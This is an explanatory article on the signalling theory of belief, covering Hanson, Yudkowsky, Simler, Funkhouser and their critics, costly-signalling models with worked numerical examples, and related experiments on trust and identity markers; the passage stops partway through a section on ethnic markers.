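# Signalling theory of belief: why people hold beliefs that mark identity, and how accurate such beliefs are

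## Hanson's comparison of beliefs with clothes

According to the signalling theory of belief, people may hold or profess a belief partly because of what it shows others about them, such as that they are loyal members of a group, or that they are clever or kind. Its proponents apply it mainly to politics, religion and similar subjects, which people discuss a great deal and seldom have to act on, and not to beliefs about everyday objects such as stairs.

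The best-known statement of the idea is a short post, *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, that the economist Robin Hanson sent on 13 July 1997 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people interested in future technology. Hanson (1997) compared beliefs with clothing, which keeps people warm and also shows others who they are. He reported no experiment and cited no data, but he guessed which subjects the comparison fits best and gave one short argument that social life should affect what people think as well as what they say.

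### Belief, profession, signal and cue

To believe something is to take it to be true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) add in their encyclopedia article *Belief* that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Professing a belief means saying or showing that one holds it, whether or not one does. Everyday English uses "belief" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion in this subject.

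Other people can directly observe what someone professes to believe, but they have to use words, behaviour and facial expressions to infer the person's actual beliefs. As the philosopher Eric Funkhouser notes in *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), psychologists call this ordinary ability "mindreading".

A signal is a trait or act that exists because of its effect on those who observe it. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of a student who puts on a T-shirt of her favourite band in the hope of meeting people with similar tastes. A cue also informs observers but does not exist for that purpose. An injured deer's limp is a cue because a wolf can learn from it that the deer will be easy prey, and the deer gains nothing from this. Biologists usually require that a signal evolved genetically because of its effect on others. Smaldino allows that a signal could instead arise through learning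 or deliberate choice, and this broader definition is the one that matters for human beliefs.

Almost any visible belief is a cue to something about the person who holds it. When a man takes an umbrella, an onlooker can tell that he expects rain and may conclude that he is cautious, but the man did not form the belief for the onlooker's sake. Calling a belief a signal is a claim about why someone holds it, so showing that people draw conclusions from the belief is not enough to support that claim.

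### The two roles

Hanson argues that beliefs, like clothes, have a functional role and a social role. The functional role of clothes is to keep people warm or cool, protect them from injury and help them carry things. Because others usually see them, clothes also have a social role, which is to let people identify with a group, show some independence or creativity, and signal wealth, profession and status. The functional role of beliefs is to help people choose actions that will get them what they want. Because other people notice and react to many beliefs, beliefs can also serve the same social purposes as clothes.

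In Hanson's examples, believing that the local sports team will do well can help someone associate with the place where he lives, and believing that his own future looks bright can help him attract a mate. Believing that a Democrat would make a better president can signal that someone cares about others. A person who thinks UFOs are aliens may come across as an independent thinker, while one who thinks they are bunk displays a scientific education. Both UFO beliefs bring a social reward, so we cannot tell from the reward alone which is right.

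These are all claims about what a belief could help someone signal. They make it plausible that the belief is a cue that benefits the believer, but they don't show whether he holds it because of that benefit.

The word "functional" caused some confusion, since impressing people is also a function. Steve Witham, replying on the list four days later, quoted Hanson as conceding the point and wondering whether "social" and "non-social" would have been better labels. Witham also noticed that Hanson counted enhancing the figure among the functional uses of clothes. In a later version of the essay, Hanson dropped that item and explained that by "functional" he meant serving individual, personal functions. The revised distinction separates benefits that depend on how others react to a belief from those that do not.

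### When each role dominates

In Hanson's account, whether a belief's functional or social role dominates depends on how closely other people watch and respond to what a person believes about the subject, and on how much that person suffers for being wrong. He expects the functional role to dominate when others pay little attention and errors do the believer serious harm, as in small military missions and small engineering projects. He expects the social role to dominate in large elections and abstract questions of philosophy, religion or science, where social interest is high and mistakes do the believer little harm.

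A false belief about the candidates in a large election usually has little personal consequence for the voter who holds it, because one vote almost never decides the result. Voters' false beliefs may harm the whole country, but no single voter has much to gain by correcting her own. An engineer who misjudges a load is more likely to face personal consequences for the mistake.

Hanson opened the later version with a passage from the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier that already contains part of this idea. Lavoisier wrote that experience soon corrects a child who misjudges which things around him are harmful. In the sciences, he wrote, false judgments affect neither our existence nor our welfare, and imagination and self-love are free to lead people beyond the facts. Hanson added to this account an audience that watches what people believe.

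Hanson makes predictions for only two of the four combinations of his two variables. He does not say what happens when nobody is watching and mistakes have no consequences, or when many people are watching and mistakes have serious ones. The second gap matters more because such cases are common. Funkhouser mentions a job applicant whose unwarranted confidence impresses an employer and who then takes on tasks beyond his abilities. Hanson's own example of the bright future looks like another such case. Predicting what such a person will believe requires knowing the relative strength of the two pressures, and the essay gives no way to measure either.

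Hanson returned to the comparison in *Enhancing our truth orientation* (2009), a chapter in the volume *Human Enhancement*. In a harsh environment, people choose clothes mainly for safety and comfort; in mild weather they choose them mainly for appearance, to show their figure, their creativity and their allegiances. Likewise, people may mainly want accurate beliefs when the stakes are high, and when a belief has few direct personal consequences they "in effect" care mainly about the image it helps them project. This version is simpler than the 1997 one, with a single scale from harsh to mild and no separate mention of monitoring, and it moves the figure to the social side. Because of the words "in effect", Hanson's claim doesn't require people to think about their image when forming a belief, only that their beliefs turn out as if they had.

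### The parka under the bikini

Hanson says it is typically hard to say one thing and believe another, so a belief's role in estimating what is true conflicts with its role in pleasing friends. He illustrates this with clothes. If a bikini could completely hide a parka worn beneath it, bikinis might catch on even in the Arctic, because nobody would have to choose between looking good and staying warm. Similarly, if people could choose their outward behaviour independently of their inner beliefs, those beliefs would never need to be anything but the best estimate a brain can feasibly compute. They would still contain errors, because thinking takes time and effort, but none of the errors would be there to impress others.

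Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people could show one belief while holding another, they could collect the social rewards by show alone, and their inner beliefs could simply be their best estimates.
2. Showing one belief while holding another is typically hard.
3. So someone who wants the social rewards of a belief will usually have to hold it.
4. The belief with the best social rewards is not always the best estimate.
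5. **Therefore** the two roles conflict, and people have to trade one off against the other.

Hanson states the first two steps and the conclusion but leaves out the fourth step, which the argument needs. "If pretending were easy, there would be no conflict" and "pretending is hard" do not together imply that there is a conflict. If the audience rewarded people only for being right, there would be no conflict, however bad everyone was at pretending. His examples make the fourth step easy to accept, since a fan's confidence in the home team presumably does not match the team's chances very closely.

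The second step is an empirical claim about people, and Hanson gives no evidence for it. In *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, Kevin Simler, a writer whose own version of the theory is discussed below, treats the matter as a question of whether lying or believing is easier. A lie is enough for a small, one-off deception, but if the deception is complicated and has to last for years in front of several audiences, believing it is probably easier than lying.

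Hanson says that, given what people typically want, it is not obvious that they give too much weight to the social role of beliefs. Someone who gives up a little accuracy about the presidency and keeps her friends may have done well by her own standards, since accuracy there would not have benefited her.

### Yudkowsky: belief as attire

Ten years later Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed the clothing image for a narrower purpose. In a series of online essays about rationality, he had been sorting beliefs by whether they control what a person expects to experience. One of the essays, *Belief in Belief*, takes up the astronomer Carl Sagan's parable of a man who claims that there is a dragon in his garage. When his visitors want to see it, he explains that it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says that it makes no sound. They suggest throwing flour into the air to reveal its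 outline, and he says that flour passes through it.

Yudkowsky points out that this man must have an accurate picture of the garage somewhere in his mind, since he knows in advance exactly which results he will need to excuse. He behaves like someone who thinks it right to believe in a dragon, though he does not expect to find one. Yudkowsky calls this "belief in belief", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

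In *Belief as Attire* (2007) Yudkowsky calls beliefs that control anticipation "proper" and the other kinds "improper". A proper belief can be false, as when someone really expects prayer to cure a sick baby. To the improper kinds he adds belief as group identification, and he credits Hanson with the clothing metaphor. Hanson's clothes both keep out the cold and make an impression, but Yudkowsky's examples are a priest's vestments and a Jewish skullcap, which nobody wears for warmth. Choosing garments with almost no practical function makes it easier to treat the corresponding beliefs as a separate kind.

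Yudkowsky's main example is how Americans talk about the hijackers of September 11, 2001. He thinks it is obvious that the hijackers saw themselves as heroes defending the truth. But saying so in an Alabama bar would sound like siding with the enemy, even if the speaker meant only to describe how the enemy thinks. Americans are supposed to call the attack cowardly.

Some readers disagreed in the comments under the post. One suggested that most people who call the attacks cowardly mean that the hijackers struck at civilians who could not fight back, which is an ordinary claim about what happened. That seems right, and the problem extends well beyond this case. People can use the same sentence to describe something or to signal their identity, and a listener cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

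Yudkowsky adds to Hanson's comparison an explanation of why people can be passionate about beliefs that mark group identity. He suspects, though he says he is no expert, that people who merely think they ought to believe something cannot feel as strongly as those who do believe it. But people cheer for their team with real feeling, and they will die for their tribe. Yudkowsky argues that once someone identifies with a group, he will express its beliefs with all the passion he feels about belonging to it. If he is right, a speaker's passion is poor evidence that the speaker expects anything in particular to happen.

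When members of the forum Less Wrong discussed Yudkowsky's essay again in 2011, one of them drew two predictions from it. Among beliefs that do not control what people expect to happen, people should more often profess those that tie them to a group they want to be in, and they should profess them more passionately. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had described a category of belief without explaining why anyone's beliefs fall into it. This is a fair criticism of the essay, though Hanson's two variables partly fill the gap because they at least help identify the subjects on which to look for such beliefs.

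### Simler: beliefs as employees

Simler (2016), who calls Hanson's essay probably the original statement of the two functions of belief, compares beliefs to employees instead of clothes. In *Crony Beliefs*, he imagines a property developer called Acme in the town of Nepotsville, where companies that hire the city council's friends and relatives get their permits and contracts, and companies that refuse face lawsuits and bad press. Acme needs competent people to finish its buildings on time, but it also hires the mayor's nephew Robert as a business analyst, a job he isn't qualified for, to keep the mayor friendly. Robert makes spreadsheets and attends meetings, so he might look like a normal employee. The company's treatment of him shows that he isn't one, because he keeps his job despite doing it badly.

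On this analogy, the brain adopts beliefs for the same two reasons. It adopts "merit beliefs" because they help a person act effectively in the world, and "crony beliefs" because of the impression they make on other people. The labels refer to the source of the reward, and Simler warns that a merit belief can be false and a crony belief true. He says only that merit beliefs are more likely to be true.

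Simler also says, soon after making this division, that it is not sharp. Robert could be a good analyst and still be the mayor's nephew. Similarly, someone who believes that her team is competent uses the belief in deciding whether to stay on the team, and her colleagues trust her more for expressing it. Simler therefore rates every belief on two separate scales, pragmatic value and social value, and a belief can have any combination of the two. He calls a belief "merit" when its pragmatic value is far greater and "crony" when its social value is far greater. Both values can also be large, a case that Hanson's predictions leave out.

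Simler's test case is climate change. He says that unless a reader is radically uncertain about it, her view is a crony belief, whichever side she is on and however carefully she has read. He calls it that because hardly anyone can take an action whose personal payoff depends on the answer, not because he thinks she is wrong. His exceptions are a homeowner moving inland from the Florida coast and an investor or insurer whose money depends on the future climate. For everyone else, the rewards come from other people's judgments. Simler is applying Hanson's idea of a personal penalty, but less cautiously. The low penalty shows that little keeps such beliefs accurate, but it does not show that social reward produced any particular one. A reader might have formed hers out of curiosity or by trusting a good textbook.

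Simler partly admits this elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that each person has so many audiences and possible motives that an outsider can never know for certain why someone adopted a given belief. His largest claim is that social incentives are at the root of all our biggest thinking errors. He immediately adds that he does not have much confidence in this claim and has put it forward to draw out counterarguments. He still develops it by imagining *Solo sapiens*, a species as intelligent as ours but with no social life, and predicts that its mistakes would be small, random and easy to correct.

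### Whether the social kind is belief at all

Hanson's parka argument assumes that a single belief both guides a person's expectations and serves as social display. Social pressure therefore distorts what people really think, because they cannot separate the two. Yudkowsky shares the clothing metaphor but doubts that the socially useful item is a belief; he says that what he calls improper beliefs are arguably "not belief at all". The man with the dragon displays one thing and expects another, so his picture of the garage stays accurate. To the extent that beliefs about politics or religion resemble his, the conflict between accuracy and display is milder than Hanson thought, because people keep their accurate expectations whatever they display.

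Simler's view is closer to Hanson's. He defines beliefs as the representations that make up the brain's map of the world. People treat these as true, often without putting them into words, as when someone sits down without checking for the chair. Crony beliefs are part of that map. But Simler also thinks that something in the brain must be dimly aware of which beliefs are cronies, or it would not protect them, and in his appendix he describes a continuum from fully internalised beliefs to bald-faced lies. He adds that people readily ignore their crony beliefs when acting on them would be inconvenient. If action is the mark of belief, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini hold, this supports much of Yudkowsky's view.

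Philosophers have a similar dispute. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that some class religious and political convictions as a separate kind of mental state because they seem to respond so little to evidence. Others reply that these are ordinary beliefs, but that something else masks their response to evidence, such as the need to protect one's self-image. Funkhouser fully agrees with Hanson. Describing his book project *The Signaling Mind*, he holds that some beliefs function primarily as signals and are "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". His best example is a person whose scepticism about Covid pleases his friends and also leads him to refuse the vaccine. Unlike the man with the dragon, who never faces consequences for what he says, this person risks his health by acting on the belief, so it seems to meet any reasonable test of a genuine one.

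## When a belief works as a signal

If anyone could win a group's trust by reciting its creed, the creed would soon stop being a reason to trust anyone. The group would stop rewarding people for reciting it, and the reward would no longer shape what they say or believe. A signalling theory of belief therefore has to explain why people the group shouldn't trust don't send the signal too. Economists and biologists worked on this problem in the 1970s, using schooling and peacocks' tails as examples.

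### Schooling as a signal to employers

An employer usually can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how schooling could help the employer tell them apart even if it taught them nothing useful. In his numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, however long they study. A level y of schooling costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

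Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level of schooling, r, and 1 to everyone else. Pay doesn't rise with schooling below r or beyond it, so each worker chooses either r or none. A less productive worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − r with it, so she skips it if r is greater than 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − r/2 with schooling, so she chooses it if r is less than 2. If r is between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers get schooling. If r is 1.5, for instance, schooling would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25.

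The employer expected graduates to be more productive, and every hire confirms it, so he has no reason to change his wages. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable situation in which only one type of person finds it worth sending the signal. It depends on what Spence calls his critical assumption, that schooling is less of a burden for able people. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

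The applicant only has to notice that graduates earn more; she doesn't have to think of herself as signalling. The arrangement can also leave all the workers worse off. Without schooling, the employer would pay every worker their average product, which is 1.5 if the two types are equally common. That is more than either type ends up with when r is 1.5, yet no worker can do better by dropping out alone.

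Spence uses "signal" for any visible characteristic that a person can change, which excludes characteristics such as age. The definition that matters for belief is stricter, because it also specifies why the characteristic exists.

### Whether honest signals have to be costly

Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's plumage attracts females because it makes survival harder. A male who survives despite it must be in good condition. Zahavi generalised this into the handicap principle, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Many social scientists used the principle to explain apparently wasteful human behaviour, including religious ritual.

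Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the rule is wrong and that biologists accepted it through a misunderstanding. Many thought that Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model had vindicated Zahavi. In that model, an increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one, and each male displays as much as is worthwhile for him. The strong male displays more because the same display does him less harm. He gains nothing from the waste itself, and he would be better off if he could get the same result with less harm to himself.

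Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) later generalised this point in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, deriving the full range of cost functions that allow honest signalling in a large class of models. They found that the cost a cheat would face keeps a signal honest. An honest signaller can face a high cost, face no cost or even benefit from the signal before anyone responds to it. Earlier models had ruled out the last two possibilities by assuming that the weakest individuals face no cost and that costs always rise as the signal gets stronger.

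The peacock's train, Zahavi's favourite example, doesn't fit his rule very well either. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the train did not hinder movement, and in which males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones. The philosopher Dan Williams used a simpler example, a lion's roar, in an interview that the podcast Hear This Idea summarised as *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. A loud roar takes a large lion very little effort, but it is still informative because a small lion can't produce one.

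The mathematics shows only that honest equilibria exist. Számadó and colleagues stress that a population might never reach one, or might settle into an equilibrium where some signals are dishonest.

### A creed that pays only the committed

The same reasoning applies to a group that wants to know whom it can trust. Suppose the group gives trusted members help, friendship and business worth 10 in total, and trusts whoever professes its creed. Professing the creed is a burden of 4 for a committed person, because outsiders sometimes mock her. It is a burden of 14 for an opportunist, because he also has to sit through meetings that bore him, watch what he says and give up friends he would rather keep.

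The committed person gains 10 − 4 = 6 by professing the creed, so she does. The opportunist would get 10 − 14 = −4, so he doesn't. Only committed people profess the creed, so the group is right to trust those who do.

Now suppose the meetings move online and the opportunist's cost falls to 6. He would gain 10 − 6 = 4 by professing the creed, so he professes it too. The committed members and their costs haven't changed, but observers can no longer learn anything from their profession of the creed, a result game theorists call pooling.

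The signal separates the two types when the benefit is larger than the committed person's cost and smaller than the opportunist's. With the benefit fixed at 10, other costs give these results:

| Cost to the committed | Cost to the opportunist | Who professes | What observers learn from a profession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14 | Only the committed | The person is committed |
| 4 | 6 | Everyone | Nothing |
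| 0 | 14 | Only the committed | The person is committed |
| 9 | 9 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 12 | 14 | Nobody | There are no professions to learn from |

Some groups demand very demanding proofs of loyalty, but the difficulty helps only if it keeps opportunists out without driving committed members away. A creed that is equally hard for both to profess doesn't show who is committed, however hard it is. A creed can be perfectly informative even when the committed profess it with no difficulty, as long as it deters opportunists.

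The size of the benefit also matters. If the group became richer and membership were worth 15, opportunists would join even at a cost of 14. If their cost were 6, the group could keep them out by cutting the benefit to 5. The two types might also value membership differently. Suppose professing the creed costs everyone 8, and membership is worth 10 to someone who means to stay for life but 5 to someone who will leave within a year. Only the first will profess it. Penn and Számadó note that such differences in benefit can keep signals honest.

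Real groups probably fall somewhere between perfect separation and none. In a group of 60 committed people and 40 opportunists, 10 of the opportunists might be good actors with a cost of only 6. Seventy people would then profess the creed and 60 of them would mean it, so a member could be about 86% confident that someone who professes it is committed, compared with 60% for a person picked at random. That difference may well be enough to make the creed a useful signal.

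### Funkhouser's account

So far the signal has been a profession. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, argues that the belief itself can be the signal. He reaches the conclusion by analysis and reports no experiment. His case comes down to roughly this:

1. People can detect what others believe.
2. A belief often gives those who detect it further information that matters to them.
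3. They treat the believer differently because of it.
4. Beliefs vary, and people are more likely to acquire, keep or pass on the ones that get them treated well.
5. **So** people hold some beliefs partly because of the effect on those who detect them, and these beliefs are signals.

Funkhouser estimates that children can detect beliefs from around 15 months, though they take a few more years to integrate this ability with their others. He distinguishes it from recognising what someone is trying to do. An animal that follows another's gaze may work out what the other is after without understanding that the other has beliefs, and a belief could not be a signal to such an audience.

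A listener needs background knowledge to infer more about a speaker from a stated belief. If she hears someone deny climate change, she can guess that the speaker is a Republican only if she knows which party's supporters tend to say this. People act on such guesses before they have seen how the speaker behaves.

All this would be equally true if beliefs were only cues. For them to be signals, good treatment must also affect which beliefs people have. Funkhouser allows for three ways this might happen. Biological evolution could favour broad tendencies, such as thinking too well of oneself. He thinks specific beliefs mostly owe their signalling function to cultural transmission or individual learning. For example, a newcomer to a town might find that her neighbours go quiet when she voices a doubt and cheer up when she agrees with them, and after a year the doubt may no longer occur to her.

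She need not notice any of this, just as Spence's applicant need not think about signalling. In *Thoughts for Sale*, Funkhouser doubts that people are aware of such motives. He concludes that better information will not be enough to change these beliefs while the social rewards for holding them stay the same.

The feedback can work in several ways. A man who thinks taxes are too high may start to say so more often because his friends like to hear it. He may come to think that taxes are ruinous, a view that is easier to notice. People who agree with him but don't want to look like members of his party may change their minds, which makes the view a better guide to party membership. Or someone with no opinion about taxes may adopt the view to fit in. Funkhouser counts all four as ways in which a belief can become a signal. In the first, though, the man would have held the same opinion anyway,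 and signalling explains only why he talks about it so much.

Funkhouser says that few of the beliefs others can detect ever become signals. He excludes memories of particular events, perceptual beliefs and everyday knowledge such as the best route home from work, because people don't share and display these widely enough. For the remaining candidates, he asks whether the belief conveys the information reliably, whether an easier signal such as a red hat would work as well, whether being wrong would be too harmful, and whether the audience gains anything by attending to the signal. If the audience gains nothing, it should eventually learn to ignore the signal.

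In *A tribal mind*, Funkhouser (2020) applies the theory to climate change denial and religious belief, and claims that it can explain both where such beliefs come from and how they might change. This claim is the most useful one to test. In his Hear This Idea interview, Williams suggests some signs that a belief works as a signal, such as people advertising it and its being most common among those with the most to gain from showing loyalty. He doesn't regard any one sign as conclusive. People also advertise beliefs that they think are important and true, so the second sign seems more useful than the first.

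### How audiences respond

The evidence that people respond to religious signals is better than the evidence that those signals are accurate. *Explaining costly religious practices* (2022) lists three things that should be true if a signal distinguishes people who have a trait from those who don't: receivers respond to the signal, it goes together with the trait, and differences in cost or benefit explain why it does. Several studies support the first, finding that people think better of those who wear religious badges, make costly donations, attend synagogue often or observe dietary and sexual taboos. Only one of these studies also tested whether the good opinion was justified, and it found that frequent synagogue-goers were more cooperative in an economic game. The third is the hardest to confirm, partly because researchers struggle to measure the costs and benefits. All of this evidence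 concerns visible practices, which take more effort than stating an opinion.

*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a bare opinion about abortion. It analysed answers from 1,776 pro-choice and pro-life adults recruited online. Each participant read a Wikipedia-style biography of a fictional researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. In the high-expertise version, the researcher had a degree in medicine, had studied the subject since graduating and had written two earlier books. In the low-expertise version, the researcher had a degree in mechanical engineering, had spent ten years at a consulting company and had turned to the subject only three years before the best-seller. The biography also described the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, or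 left out the researcher's views. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they trusted the researcher as a source on abortion.

Both expertise and agreement raised trust, but agreement mattered more. The standard measure of effect size that Güngör and colleagues used, which roughly gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with each factor, was 0.195 for the researcher's views and 0.075 for expertise. The average ratings give a better idea of what this means:

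| Researcher | Average trust (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Low expertise, shares the participant's view | 5.05 |
| High expertise, view unknown | 4.92 |
| High expertise, holds the opposite view | 4.01 |
| Low expertise, view unknown | 3.98 |

Taking the participant's side gained the engineer about 1.07 points, slightly more than the 0.94-point gap between the two researchers when their views were unknown. Taking the opposing side removed almost all of the doctor's advantage from a medical career. The effect of views is more than twice the effect of career because it measures the full difference between an ally and an opponent. Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased, and those with stronger moral convictions about abortion distinguished more sharply between allies and opponents.

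The participants did recognise the signs of expertise. In another of the experiments, 498 people judged experts without knowing the experts' opinions, and years of research and a relevant degree raised trust the most. When Güngör and colleagues asked 208 people what matters in an expert, the respondents did not rate politics as highly relevant.

These results fit Funkhouser's claim that people treat others differently because of their beliefs, but there is another possible explanation. Someone who is sure that abortion is wrong has some reason to think that an expert who defends it has made a mistake, and may trust the expert less without caring which side the expert is on. This doesn't fully explain the results, because participants also rated the researcher's academic background as more relevant when they agreed with the researcher, and agreement doesn't make an engineering degree more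 relevant to medicine. But that effect was much smaller than the effect on trust. The choice of topic also matters, since Güngör and colleagues picked abortion because most people already have a view on it, and they suggest that expertise might outweigh agreement on less contested subjects.

The experiment also can't show that experts adopt opinions because of the trust they bring, since its experts were fictional, but it does show that they would have something to gain. An engineer speaking about abortion could earn about as much trust by taking a side as by retraining as a doctor, at least among the half of the public that shares his view.

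### Why not just pretend?

People can't observe each other's beliefs directly, though Williams says in the Hear This Idea interview that words and behaviour mostly make them as good as visible. But if an audience has only words and behaviour to go on, a person could say and do the right things without holding the belief. Laboratory studies of lie detection suggest that this pretence would often succeed, since people judging strangers' statements do only slightly better than chance.

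Hanson simply assumed that pretending is hard. Williams adds that a pretender has to remember what he has told everyone and probably feels uncomfortably fake. Sincere belief, meanwhile, seldom does a voter much harm. Funkhouser's explanation depends more on the audience. Anyone can put on a shirt or make an assertion, so listeners have to watch for insincerity, and he thinks they usually do.

Poor lie detection is less of a problem for this reply than it first appears, because a laboratory judge sees a stranger once, while a group watches its members for years. Suppose that faking the creed takes effort worth 2, that a faker has a 10% chance of exposure each year, and that if exposed he would lose friends and reputation worth 30. If the group gives him a benefit of 10 after one year, his average loss from faking is 2 + 3 = 5, so he should fake. If the group makes him wait five years, his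 chance of exposure rises to about 41% and his average loss to roughly 14, so he should stay away or find a way to believe.

The weak point is the 10%, because something has to give the faker away, and for many political and philosophical opinions it's hard to see what that would be. Someone who only pretends to expect a flood next week will give himself away by not moving his furniture, but a person who pretends to believe that the last election was stolen may never have to do anything a sincere believer would do differently. Because nobody acts on the answers to such questions, being wrong is harmless and pretending is safe. So people have the least need to believe what they say on the subjects where Hanson most expected social beliefs. The argument for sincere belief is stronger where a group demands regular sacrifices or its members hear each other's private conversations.

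Funkhouser accepts part of this. He says that belief signalling probably occurs only where no easier or more credible method is available, and that whether people have an incentive to believe outright depends on the case. He also mentions sincere believers who still mislead their audience, such as a climate sceptic who is not a reliable Republican. A group looking for loyalty has to find out both whether a person believes its creed and whether people who believe it are loyal, and a perfect lie detector would settle only the first.

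For some purposes, the speaker's sincerity makes no difference. Wernerfelt (2024), in *The origin and function of arbitrary signals*, models people who deny an election result in order to join a group they find attractive. Their statement is credible as a signal because other people think it false and think less of anyone who makes it. Sincere and insincere speakers both lose esteem this way, so Wernerfelt calls it immaterial whether they believe what they say. If pretending turned out to be common and easy, a signalling theory of what people profess could therefore still hold, but Funkhouser's theory of belief would apply to far fewer cases.

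### Signals to oneself

The philosopher Neil Levy (2018) finds Funkhouser's case persuasive but too narrow. In *Showing our seams*, he argues that it leaves out beliefs that send signals to the believer himself, and states that fall short of full belief. He thinks those states have a better claim to be a distinct psychological kind than the beliefs Funkhouser picked out, which bears on whether people believe what they profess.

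Signalling to oneself makes more sense if people are unsure what sort of person they are and look for evidence, since otherwise they would seem to know already whatever the signal could tell them. In *Past Actions as Self-Signals*, Lee, Hochman and colleagues (2016) report three experiments in which earlier self-interested thoughts or behaviour made people less likely to act on their stated concern for the environment. They interpret this as people drawing conclusions about themselves from what they had done. A belief might work similarly. A man who finds that he still accepts every article of his church's creed can take this as proof that he is a faithful member. However, the experiments don't show that anyone holds a belief for this reason.

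Funkhouser took up the suggestion in 2021 and now says that beliefs can function as signals to oneself when they bring benefits such as self-esteem or motivation. He adds that an inflated opinion of oneself, which psychologists usually explain by self-esteem, might instead exist to impress employers and partners.

This makes the theory more plausible and harder to test. Hanson expected social beliefs where other people are watching. If a person can be his own audience, he might keep a belief that marks his identity even if he has told nobody about it, so a secret belief would no longer count as evidence against a signalling origin. It's also unclear what would keep such a signal honest. In the example of the creed, the group wants to find opportunists who want to stay hidden. A person judging his own loyalty is both the signaller and the audience, and he would probably like to conclude that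 he is loyal.

### Belief without a motive

In *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a chapter for the volume *What is Belief?*, the philosophers Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum object that signalling theories pay too little attention to how minds form beliefs. They hold that people automatically believe whatever they take in and must make an effort to reject it, a view that goes back to Spinoza in the seventeenth century.

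Part of their evidence is that repetition makes people more inclined to rate a claim as true, even one they know to be false or one as silly as "The Earth is a perfect square". They also cite experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, in which people read statements while distracted by a second task. The distracted readers remembered false statements as true far more often than they remembered true statements as false. In one experiment, the statements came from a crime report and the false ones were labelled as false, but the false details still influenced the prison sentences that distracted readers recommended.

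If belief is this automatic, a person doesn't need a social motive to acquire one. Porot and Mandelbaum add that signalling could not be the only source of beliefs. To adopt the beliefs her group rewards, a person must first have accurate beliefs about what it rewards. And most beliefs, such as the belief that these trousers are too warm for the weather, have hardly anything to do with groups. They also object that signalling theorists treat beliefs as public objects rather than as states of mind that perception causes and that lead to action.

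Much of this criticism does not apply to Funkhouser's position, at least as he stated it in 2021. He says that few beliefs are signals, and the categories he excludes would cover the trousers example. The beliefs he does count as signals are private states that others have to infer, and he expects them to influence votes and moral judgments. Even if people accept claims automatically, social selection could still act afterwards. People take in far more claims than they keep, and the audience's reactions might affect which ones they reject. Porot and Mandelbaum themselves describe a "psychological immune system" that protects beliefs central to a person's self-image, and they allow that someone could accept their mechanisms and still think that belief has a social function.

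Their view is a more serious challenge to signalling theory as a rival explanation. Members of a group hear its claims constantly, so if repetition is enough to produce belief, they will come to share beliefs even if nobody ever rewards them for it. Those beliefs would reliably mark the group but be only cues. Evidence that people follow their group does little to decide between the two accounts. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study of 86 countries in which partisanship was highest just before elections, by about 6 percentage points. They suggest that people receive more political information at that time and filter it to protect their views. But people also talk about politics most around elections, and their friends care most then about which side they are on, so a signalling theorist would have predicted the same rise.

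To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary exposure and reward independently. A reporter who covers a movement for a year hears its claims every day but gains little by believing them. A recent convert may have heard them only a few times but wants very much to belong. If repetition matters more than signalling, the reporter should drift further towards the movement's beliefs than the convert, and the reverse should hold if signalling matters more.

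## Why the content of an identity marker can be arbitrary

The numerical example above gave the burdens and benefits of professing a creed but not what the creed said, and the result didn't depend on it. Members could have professed that their founder walked on water or that the best tea comes from Assam. Either profession would have shown who was committed, as long as opportunists found it too much trouble.

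An identity marker is a visible trait, habit or professed belief by which people recognise members of a group. Its content is arbitrary if it marks the group only because members share it and others do not, so different content would have worked just as well. If two football clubs swapped colours and their fans bought new scarves, people could tell the fans apart as easily as before.

### Shared inside, rare outside

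The content of an identity marker can be arbitrary without being false. Some markers, such as a scarf, are neither true nor false, and a true belief can also mark a group. In 1600, believing that the earth goes round the sun marked a person as one of a small circle of scholars. The belief is still true, but nearly everyone now holds it, so people can infer little about someone from it.

How well a belief marks a group depends on how common it is inside and outside the group. Suppose half the people in a town belong to a group, and 80% of members and 10% of everyone else hold some belief. Someone who holds it then has about an 89% chance of being a member. If 80% of outsiders held it too, the chance would be 50%, the same as for a person picked at random. To mark a smaller group equally well, a belief must be rarer among outsiders. If only a tenth of the town belonged, the 89% would drop to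 47%, and the share of outsiders holding the belief would have to fall to about 1% to raise the chance to 90%.

The truth of a claim can affect how well it marks a group, but only indirectly. When good evidence for a claim is easy to find, outsiders tend to accept the claim too, and it no longer distinguishes the group. Lasting markers are therefore more likely to come from disputed matters, where a group can hold a view for generations without all outsiders adopting it.

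### How clothes come to predict customs

People move between ethnic groups and take their ideas with them, which should blur the differences in dress and speech that these groups use to recognise each other. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) uses a mathematical model to explain why the differences persist.

McElreath and his colleagues look at situations in which nobody gains from deceiving anyone, so their explanation doesn't depend on keeping cheats from using the marker. They reject the common answer that markers show people whom to be generous to. Selfish people could wear such a marker too, just as opportunists can profess a creed, and it would soon mean little.

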